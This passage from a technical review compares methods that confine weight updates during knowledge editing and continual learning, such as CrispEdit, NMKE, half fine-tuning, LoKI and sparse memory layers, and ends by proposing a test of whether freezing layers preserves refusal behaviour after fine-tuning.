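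To find those directions in a large matrix, Ikram and colleagues use Kronecker-factored curvature, which builds an approximation from two much smaller matrices:

$$G \approx A\otimes S$$

$A$ is the average outer product of the matrix's inputs, and $S$ is the same average for the gradients at its outputs. For one MLP matrix of Qwen3-1.7B, the exact curvature matrix would have about $1.6\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 42 million. $A$ contains the same kind of information as ROME's $C$, and $S$ adds information about how strongly the final loss responds to each output.

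Each direction in this approximation pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its curvature is the product of those two directions' values. If the input values are 10 and 0.1 and the output values are 5 and 0.2, the four products are 50, 2, 0.5 and 0.02. To block 90% of the total curvature, CrispEdit needs to block only the first direction, which holds 95%, so the edit can still use the other three.

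In matrix form, CrispEdit rotates the gradient $Q$ into these directions, sets the blocked entries to zero with a mask $M$, and rotates the result back:

$$Q_{proj} = U_S\big((U_S^\top Q\,U_A)\odot M\big)U_A^\top$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. After the rotation back, nearly every weight in the matrix can change, so this mask doesn't freeze individual weights.

AlphaEdit's rule is stricter because it forbids any change to the matrix's output on the reference inputs, while CrispEdit allows changes that barely affect the loss. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for the same matrix and reference data, every update that satisfies AlphaEdit's exact constraint lies in a direction of zero curvature and therefore also satisfies CrispEdit's exact constraint. In a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact curvature, the Kronecker approximation preserved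 old abilities almost as well as the exact version. A method based only on the inputs did worse.

### Choosing individual neurons

An edit can also be limited to selected neurons rather than whole layers. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced NMKE, which does this. In an MLP, a neuron is one entry of the widened vector, and its effect on the residual stream depends on one column of the down-projection in the notation used here. NMKE scores a neuron by how much amplifying its output raises the log-probability of the target answer. It selects neurons that help on many prompts and neurons that help strongly on at least one, then applies AlphaEdit's update only to those neurons' columns.

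When Liu and colleagues limited edits in Llama 3 8B to neurons that help on many prompts, unrelated answers changed less than with their other selection rules. In Llama 2 7B, however, switching off ten neurons that were active across biology and chemistry questions cut accuracy on college biology from 37.5% to 4.2%. Removing a neuron is a far larger change than adjusting its weights, so the damage from removal is a poor measure of the damage from editing.

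They then edited 2,000 ZsRE facts one after another in Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit alone, 32% of the edits still worked at the end, and locality, which measures how well unrelated answers were preserved, was 6%. With NMKE, the figures were 94% and 71%. After ten edits, AlphaEdit had been slightly better on all three measures, so the mask's benefit appeared as the edits accumulated.

### Does direction or location matter more?

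As far as the ablations show, both can prevent most of the damage, and neither is clearly better at it. The most useful comparison comes from the CrispEdit experiments on Llama 3 8B, in which Ikram and colleagues inserted 3,000 facts. CrispEdit trained the down-projections of five layers. Another method, LocBF-FT, fine-tuned one carefully chosen layer with no limit on direction. Each cell gives the percentage of correct new answers, followed by the average score on five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following:

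| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 / 64.2 | 1.2 / 64.2 | 9.3 / 64.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 / 51.2 | 12.3 / 39.7 | 23.3 / 53.9 |
| One chosen layer (LocBF-FT) | 69.5 / 64.1 | 61.1 / 62.4 | 50.4 / 64.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 46.5 | 74.9 / 40.0 | 72.9 / 55.8 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 / 63.8 | 79.4 / 63.4 | 77.0 / 64.1 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the general score by 10 to 25 points. Training one chosen layer prevented over 90% of that loss on every dataset, and so did CrispEdit. The two differ too little to rank, since each general test used only 200 examples.

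CrispEdit's advantage over LocBF-FT was in learning the new answers, where it scored 11 to 27 percentage points higher. With 10,000 ZsRE facts, the gap grew to 24 points (77.4% versus 53.5%). Ikram and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a single layer.

This comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of direction from that of location, because LocBF-FT may differ from plain fine-tuning in more than its choice of layer, and Ikram and colleagues don't state which layers plain fine-tuning changed. Better evidence that direction itself matters comes from varying how much reference text CrispEdit uses to estimate the curvature. Increasing it from 10 samples to 50 raised the general score on ZsRE from 53.7 to 63.3 and the share of correct new answers from 53.6% to 69.8%. A better estimate of which directions to avoid therefore improved both learning and retention. A control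 that blocked an equal number of random directions would show how much of this came from choosing the right ones.

The reported average capability loss of less than 1% fits the results for Llama 3 8B but not those for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where CrispEdit lowered the general score by 3.9 to 6.7 points. On the same model, LocBF-FT lowered it by 3.4 to 5.9 points and learned more of the new answers on one of the three datasets.

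Preserving a model's general abilities also helps the edits work. After plain fine-tuning on ZsRE, Llama 3 8B predicted 99.1% of the new answers when the test supplied the correct preceding tokens, but only 46.8% when it had to generate the answers itself. In one case it repeated "endangered species" over and over. Datta and colleagues also supplied the correct preceding tokens in their tests, so their accuracies may overstate how well edits would work in normal use.

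NMKE is evidence that the location of an edit matters, because it takes AlphaEdit, which already limits the direction of weight changes, and adds a mask that freezes some neurons. The mask can weaken AlphaEdit's limit. Suppose a reference input activates two neurons equally, and AlphaEdit changes their weights by +1 and −1 so that the effects cancel. If the mask freezes the second neuron, only the +1 remains and the output changes. NMKE still did far less damage than AlphaEdit over 2,000 edits, so confining the edits must have had a benefit that outweighed any weakening of the limit.

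The evidence that NMKE has to find the right neurons is weaker. Several ways of selecting them preserved general abilities about equally well, and the main experiments don't include a random mask of the same size. Freezing the low-scoring neurons did matter. When Liu and colleagues instead scaled each neuron's update by its score, success after 2,000 edits fell to 72% and locality to 19%.

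## Does confining updates reduce forgetting over a sequence of tasks?

Confining updates can reduce forgetting without making a model learn less. Some of the benefit probably comes from moving the weights less overall, since even training a random half of a model's matrices on each task helps. But placement matters too, because among updates of the same size, those spread evenly over the layers or confined to parameters rarely used on old data caused less forgetting than others. The evidence is clearest for models with memory layers. Several of the other experiments taught a model one new task rather than a sequence, so they are weaker evidence of how forgetting builds up.

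### Training more of the layers

Iordache and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight blocks of layers, on sequences of five or ten tasks. They updated the last one, two, three, six or all eight blocks. At each depth, they ranked five continual-learning methods, including a version of EWC, by final accuracy.

The ranking of the five methods depended on the depth. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average τ between depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Five methods form ten pairs, so on average two or three pairs changed order between two depths on Fashion-MNIST, and about one did on KMNIST. The rankings differed most between the shallowest and deepest settings.

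Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because methods with almost the same accuracy can easily switch ranks. Repeated runs at one depth would show how often that happens. Iordache and colleagues also kept each method's settings the same at all depths, and a penalty that suits full training may be too strong or too weak when only one block can change. Still, the method that performs best when all layers are trainable may not be the best choice when most are frozen.

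Deeper training was also associated with more forgetting. Iordache and colleagues examined this most closely for Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the model's outputs for old tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gradient size and the amount of forgetting both rose with depth. The other methods mostly followed the same pattern, although a middle depth sometimes led to more forgetting than a greater one.

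The gradients grow partly because unfreezing more weights adds more terms to the gradient's norm. Larger gradients can't fully explain the forgetting. With Gradient Episodic Memory, which adjusts each step to avoid raising the loss on stored examples from earlier tasks, forgetting still increased even though the gradients were about the same size at every depth.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about transformers. A network with one trainable block may forget less only because it learned less, and the forgetting scores don't correct for that. The network also started from random weights, so its frozen blocks had never learned anything, whereas the frozen layers of a pretrained language model already contain useful features.

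### Training a random half on each task

*HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler restriction on language models. Half fine-tuning (HFT) trains a new random half of the matrices for each task and freezes the rest. In every layer, it trains two of the four attention matrices. It also trains two of the three MLP matrices in half of the layers and one in the other half. It always trains the table of token vectors and the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vectors into token scores.

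They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on the eight tasks of TRACE in sequence. The table gives the average score at the end and the average change on each task since the model learned it. Subtracting the change from the final score gives a rough estimate of how well the model did right after learning, which appears in the last column:

| What could change in each round | Final score | Change since learning | Estimated score right after learning |
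|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45.7 | −10.2 | 55.9 |
| About half of the matrices, anywhere in the model | 46.9 | −9.2 | 56.1 |
| Every other layer | 47.9 | −8.3 | 56.2 |
| HFT (half of the matrices of each kind) | 51.3 | −5.6 | 56.9 |
| HFT with 39% of the layers' weights | 49.6 | −5.6 | 55.2 |
| HFT with 61% of the layers' weights | 49.9 | −5.6 | 55.5 |
| HFT with the token table and output matrix frozen | 46.1 | −2.2 | 48.3 |

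HFT forgot about half as much as full fine-tuning and learned at least as well. Freezing the token table and output matrix (last row) led to the least forgetting, but mainly because the model had learned much less.

The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the differences. Forgetting was the same whether HFT trained 39, 50 or 61% of the layers' weights. With about half of the weights trainable, spreading them evenly over every layer led to less forgetting than training every other layer. HFT changes which weights it trains each round, so if the every-other-layer version always trained the same layers, that could explain part of the gap.

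LoRA's results are further evidence that training few parameters does not ensure little forgetting. In the same experiment, its final score was only 6.4, and its change since learning was −45.2. Hui and colleagues suggest that the adapters had too little capacity for eight tasks. LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning in the BERT experiments described earlier, so its effect on forgetting depends on the setting.

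One likely reason HFT reduces forgetting is that it moves the weights less. It can't work by finding the weights that matter least to old tasks, because it picks matrices at random. Hui and colleagues found that how far a matrix moved from its starting point grew linearly with the number of rounds in which it was trained. Matrices selected in all eight rounds moved about as far as under full fine-tuning, but the average matrix is selected in only four. A useful comparison would be full fine-tuning with a learning rate low enough to move the weights as little as HFT does, because lowering the learning rate alone greatly reduced forgetting in the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues.

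The benefit was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model. HFT raised its final score from 49.0 to 52.0, but the average drop in score after learning a task shrank only from 9.4 to 8.5 points, so most of the gain came from learning the tasks better. Replay, which here mixed 10% of the earlier data into training, worked better than HFT in both models. With replay and full fine-tuning, the smaller model finished at 54.3 and forgot nothing on average. Adding HFT to replay didn't change the smaller model's final score, but raised the larger model's from 54.7 to 57.4.

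Any method that trains part of a model, including FGGM, needs to beat this kind of random choice.

### Choosing places from the new data

An earlier approach looked for the layers that respond most to changed facts. Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, continued to pretrain GPT-2 on each year's edits to Wikipedia. They treated the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately and computed a relative gradient for every part $l$:

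$$R_l = \frac{\|\nabla_l L_{\text{changed facts}}\|}{\|\nabla_l L_{\text{ordinary text}}\|}$$

The numerator comes from sentences in which the model must predict a fact that has changed, such as who holds an office. The denominator comes from random passages of the new training text. Fernandez and colleagues trained only the parts with an above-average $R_l$. In another version, they trained every part but lowered each part's learning rate in proportion to $R_l$.

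These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 after two yearly updates. They are perplexities, which measure how unexpected the model finds the correct answer, so lower is better:

| Training | Entities known all along | New entities | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 55.3 | 66.2 | 82.6 |
| All weights | 67.2 | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| Parts with high relative gradients | 57.8 | 63.6 | 74.9 |
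| All weights, with scaled learning rates | 57.9 | 63.5 | 78.9 |
| All weights, with old articles mixed in | 52.0 | 57.7 | 81.9 |

Training only the selected parts avoided 78% of the damage that full training did to old knowledge, and the model also learned more. But full training had made the model worse even at the new material, so it may have changed the model too much. The version with scaled learning rates supports this reading, because it could only lower the rates and it protected old knowledge just as well. A lower rate for all parts, or a random choice of parts, might have done the same.

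The larger GPT-2, with 770 million parameters, benefited much less. After one update, perplexity on old entities rose from 30.9 to 34.8 with full training and to 34.1 with training limited to the selected parts, so most of the increase remained. Mixing in old articles lowered it to 28.7, but the model then learned the changed facts less well.

The relative gradient, like new-task Fisher information, is computed only from the new task's data, so it doesn't measure how much the model's existing knowledge depends on a layer.

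Zhang, Fan and colleagues, in *Sparse Tuning Enhances Plasticity in PTM-based Continual Learning*, choose single weights instead. Their method, MIST, prepares a pretrained vision transformer before each new task and then hands it to an existing continual-learning method. It has three parts:

1. **Select 5% of the weights.** MIST uses a contrastive loss, which is low when images of the same class have similar vectors and images of different classes don't. It adds up each weight's gradient over batches, squares the sum, and keeps the weights with the highest values.
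2. **Train them with the same loss.** The usual classification loss plays no part in this stage.
3. **Skip most of them at each step.** MIST randomly drops 90% of the selected gradients in every batch, so only about 0.5% of the model changes at a time.

MIST adds up the gradients before squaring them, so its selection score ranks the weights by the size of their total gradient, although the paper calls the score Fisher information.

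MIST's controls hold the number of weights fixed, which makes them unusually useful. The table shows final accuracy after ten tasks when each preparation was added to RanPAC, a method that normally leaves the original weights frozen. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renderings of familiar objects, and Cars contains models of car:

| Preparation before each task | ImageNet-R | Cars |
|---|---|---|
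| None | 77.9% | 74.6% |
| Train all weights | 36.7% | 11.2% |
| Train a random 5% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 5% with the largest classification gradients | 33.9% | 10.6% |
| The same 5%, with contrastive loss and gradient dropping | 68.3% | 42.0% |
| 5% with the largest contrastive gradients, classification loss | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| MIST | 81.0% | 76.4% |

When the training loss and gradient dropping were held the same, MIST's choice of weights was 12.7 points better than the choice by classification gradients on ImageNet-R and 34.4 points better on Cars. The advantage doesn't come only from selecting and training with the same loss, because selection by contrastive gradients was still far ahead when both selections were trained with the classification loss.

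The random mask's result is harder to accept. At the same learning rate, a plain gradient step on 5% of the weights is part of the full step, so it's unclear why it should do more harm than training all of them. That run may have differed in some other way or failed, so it would be risky to conclude from it that random masks are especially destructive.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also attribute much of MIST's gain in final accuracy to better learning rather than less forgetting. Accuracy was higher on each new task as well as at the end of the sequence. The largest improvements fit this explanation. SimpleCIL never changes the pretrained network, so its features can't deteriorate, yet adding MIST raised its final accuracy on ImageNet-R from 54.3% to 72.2%. Confining changes to 5% of the weights apparently made it possible to adapt the network without ruining it.

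### Writing into little-used parts

Large models seem to have spare capacity, since developers can often remove many weights with little loss in performance, and one could try to store new knowledge there. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues) looks for this capacity in the MLP down-projections. It divides each matrix into vectors, each containing all the weights that feed one entry of the residual stream.

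LoKI scores each vector by scaling its output from near zero up to its normal value in seven steps and averaging the gradient of the model's answer over those steps. It does this for questions from the knowledge test MMLU, then selects the vectors that most often score lowest for training, with the same number in every layer. The scores come from general questions rather than the new task, so LoKI, unlike MIST, uses information about what the model should keep. It needs to compute the scores only once per model.

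They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to call software functions. The last column is the average relative loss on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, coding and instruction-following:

| Method | Trainable numbers | Function-calling accuracy | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 42 million | 54.0% | 48.9% |
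| LoKI, 10% of vectors | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of vectors | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |

DoRA and the larger version of LoKI learned the task equally well, but LoKI lost only a quarter as much performance on other tasks. LoKI had 13 times as many trainable parameters, so a smaller parameter count can't be the reason. Parameter count doesn't determine how much of the model changes, though. DoRA's adapters can alter nearly every entry of the matrices they cover, while LoKI leaves about 93% of the model unchanged.

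PiSSA's large loss conflicts with the results of Pang and colleagues, in which PiSSA adapters preserved commonsense performance better than ordinary LoRA. The tasks and models differed, and the learning rates may have too. Evidently, how well a method limits forgetting in one experiment doesn't reliably predict how well it will in another.

A second experiment tested the placement directly. Wang, Ping and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to judge how relevant a text is to a search query, always with 10% of the vectors trainable:

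| Vectors trained | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores within each layer (LoKI) | 8.9% |
| Lowest scores in the whole model | 30.5% |
| Highest scores in the whole model | 39.0% |

Giving each layer an equal quota made a larger difference than choosing low scores over high ones. This may be because the highest- and lowest-scoring vectors tend to lie in the same layers, so choosing the lowest scores in the whole model concentrates training in the layers that also contain the most important vectors. The benefit of the quota agrees with the HFT result that a balanced choice within every layer works better than training whole layers. LoKI does not test a random choice with an equal quota per layer, so one can't tell how much its scores add.

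Even the low-scoring vectors contribute to the model's general performance. When Wang, Ping and colleagues set the lowest-scoring 1% to zero in the Llama model, general performance fell by 11.4% on average, compared with 36.7% for the highest-scoring 1%. The vector scores thus separate more important vectors from less important ones. Training a low-scoring vector changes its contribution without necessarily destroying it, which may be why LoKI could train 30% of the vectors with so little loss.

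Differences in learning rate again make the results hard to interpret. On the search task, LoKI's performance drop on general tests shrank from 8.9% to 0.5% as the share of trainable vectors rose from 10 to 30%, but the larger version used 0.4 times the learning rate. Full fine-tuning caused an 84% drop, though part of this is probably a failure to answer in the expected format, since the model scored exactly zero on HellaSwag, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

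Each LoKI experiment involved a single new task. If every later task trained the same low-scoring vectors, each could overwrite what the model had learned from the tasks before it, while the original abilities stayed intact.

### Memory layers that separate facts

Every token uses all the weights in an ordinary MLP, so no subset of them can isolate a fact completely. Memory layers make isolation easier. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP in layer 12 of a 22-layer model with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer runs four parallel lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the token's vector, and the layer adds up their values.

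Training all the slots that a batch uses would still cause interference, since some of them help with grammar or other general purposes. Lin and colleagues therefore borrow a score from document search, called TF-IDF, that favours words frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot $i$ it is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary web text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. They train only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

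Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. A slot that accounts for 1% of the new batch's lookups but appears in 999 background batches scores 0.00001. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine background batches scores 0.0046, about 460 times as much. The rule closely resembles the ratio of new-task to old-task Fisher information derived earlier, but it measures how often the model uses a slot rather than how sensitive the output is to it.

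In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Sparse memory fine-tuning updated 500 memory slots at each step, or about half a million parameters. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by the drop in F1 on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well.

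The optimiser accounts for some of this gap. The memory model used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while the other two used AdamW. In an additional test with SGD, LoRA reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell from 0.14 to 0.09, or by about 36%. LoRA therefore forgot less with SGD than with AdamW, but also learned less. Full fine-tuning with SGD reached 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. The memory model exceeded 0.7 on the new facts. Lin and colleagues report that the memory model still forgot less than the others when all of them used AdamW.

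Further comparisons show that placement matters within the memory itself:

- **Same number of slots, different choice.** Choosing slots only by how often the new batch used them led to similar learning but more forgetting. When only 50 slots could change, it also led to less learning.
- **A different background.** Comparing the batch with other trivia questions instead of web text gave similar learning and more forgetting, because the score no longer penalised slots that general text needs.
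- **No restriction.** Fully fine-tuning the model with the memory layer caused severe forgetting, so adding such a layer doesn't protect a model by itself.

The first two comparisons hold the architecture and the size of the selection fixed, so they are the most direct evidence in this area that the location of an update affects forgetting. They also explain why so few slots are enough. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that every paraphrase of a fact shared with the matching question, and typically found 100 to 500. In three examples, the model needed only 25 to 100 trainable slots to answer correctly.

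The total update can be large. Different facts can use different slots, so 1,000 steps that each update 500 slots could change up to half of the million-slot table. The old answers are protected because few of those slots help produce them. It is uncertain how long this protection lasts, because the background counts stay fixed. After thousands of new facts, slots that the web text rarely uses may contain facts from earlier updates, and the score does not protect those facts.

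Few existing models have such layers. When Goyal and colleagues added them to three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, discarding the original MLPs damaged the model, so they trained the new tables on general instructions before teaching it anything new. They also tried a different slot score, which compares each slot's share of lookups in the batch, $p_i$, with its share in background text, $q_i$:

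$$p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Neither score was always better. TF-IDF better preserved performance on NaturalQuestions when the model learned trivia, while the new score gave more stable results when the model learned from material based on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. In both cases, full fine-tuning raised the loss on school mathematics and learned less than the memory versions in the same number of steps. Memory layers therefore learned more and forgot less in this comparison, although a better learning rate might have helped full fine-tuning.

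Goyal and colleagues measured forgetting relative to the repaired model, so their measure leaves out abilities lost when the retrofit removed the original MLPs. A developer deciding whether to convert a model would need to compare the final result with the original model.

### Routing different text through different weights

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) extends this sparsity to attention. Its architecture, NESTOR, groups layers into blocks and divides each block into eight columns, each with its own attention and experts. A router picks the columns for each token, and further routers pick experts within them.

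Dividing a model into columns could, in principle, confine new learning without a mask. Chu and colleagues prove that in a simplified one-layer model, if a new domain uses only one column, training on it leaves the other columns unchanged, so it doesn't affect how the model handles text that uses only those columns. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, attention is shared, so training on the new domain can disturb everything else.

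To test this, they trained three models of similar initial quality on books, mathematics, code or German, always starting from the same checkpoint and using the same number of tokens. During this training they froze the routers. The table shows how much the loss fell on the new domain and how much it rose on the original web text, averaged over the four domains:

| Model | Gain on new text | Forgetting | Gain with 25% old text | Forgetting with 25% old text |
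|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.735 | 0.316 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.734 | 0.261 | 0.687 | 0.076 |
| NESTOR | 0.732 | 0.254 | 0.687 | 0.073 |

The models' gains were almost identical, so their forgetting can be compared directly. The mixture of experts forgot 17% less than the ordinary transformer, and NESTOR forgot 3% less than the mixture of experts. NESTOR's advantage appeared in all four domains, but each model was run only once per domain, and on code the difference was just 0.002.

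The small effect makes sense given how much the columns still share. Tokens use at least three of the eight columns in the first block and all eight in the last. Two tokens that each used three random columns would have at least one in common 82% of the time. Some experts are also shared between columns.

It is less certain that routing explains the larger gap between the ordinary transformer and the other two models. The sparse models had about 2.4 billion weights, compared with 1.1 billion in the ordinary one, and new information may be easier to add to a larger model without overwriting what it has already learned. An ordinary transformer with 2.4 billion weights would be a natural control, although it would also start with better predictions.

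Replay had a far greater effect than architecture. Replacing a quarter of the new text with old text reduced forgetting by about 70% in every model while lowering the gain by only about 6%. When developers still have suitable old data, choosing which weights to train is therefore more useful alongside replay than instead of it.

### Would freezing layers preserve safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. Freezing the layers that seem most responsible for refusals might not prevent this, because training other layers can change the frozen layers' inputs or override their output. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could replace a fact by editing layers far from where tracing had found it. The retention tests described above mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so good scores on them don't establish that refusals survive.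 A proper test would fine-tune models to the same performance on a new task with the suspected safety layers frozen, with an equal number of random layers frozen and with none frozen, then compare how often each model refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones.
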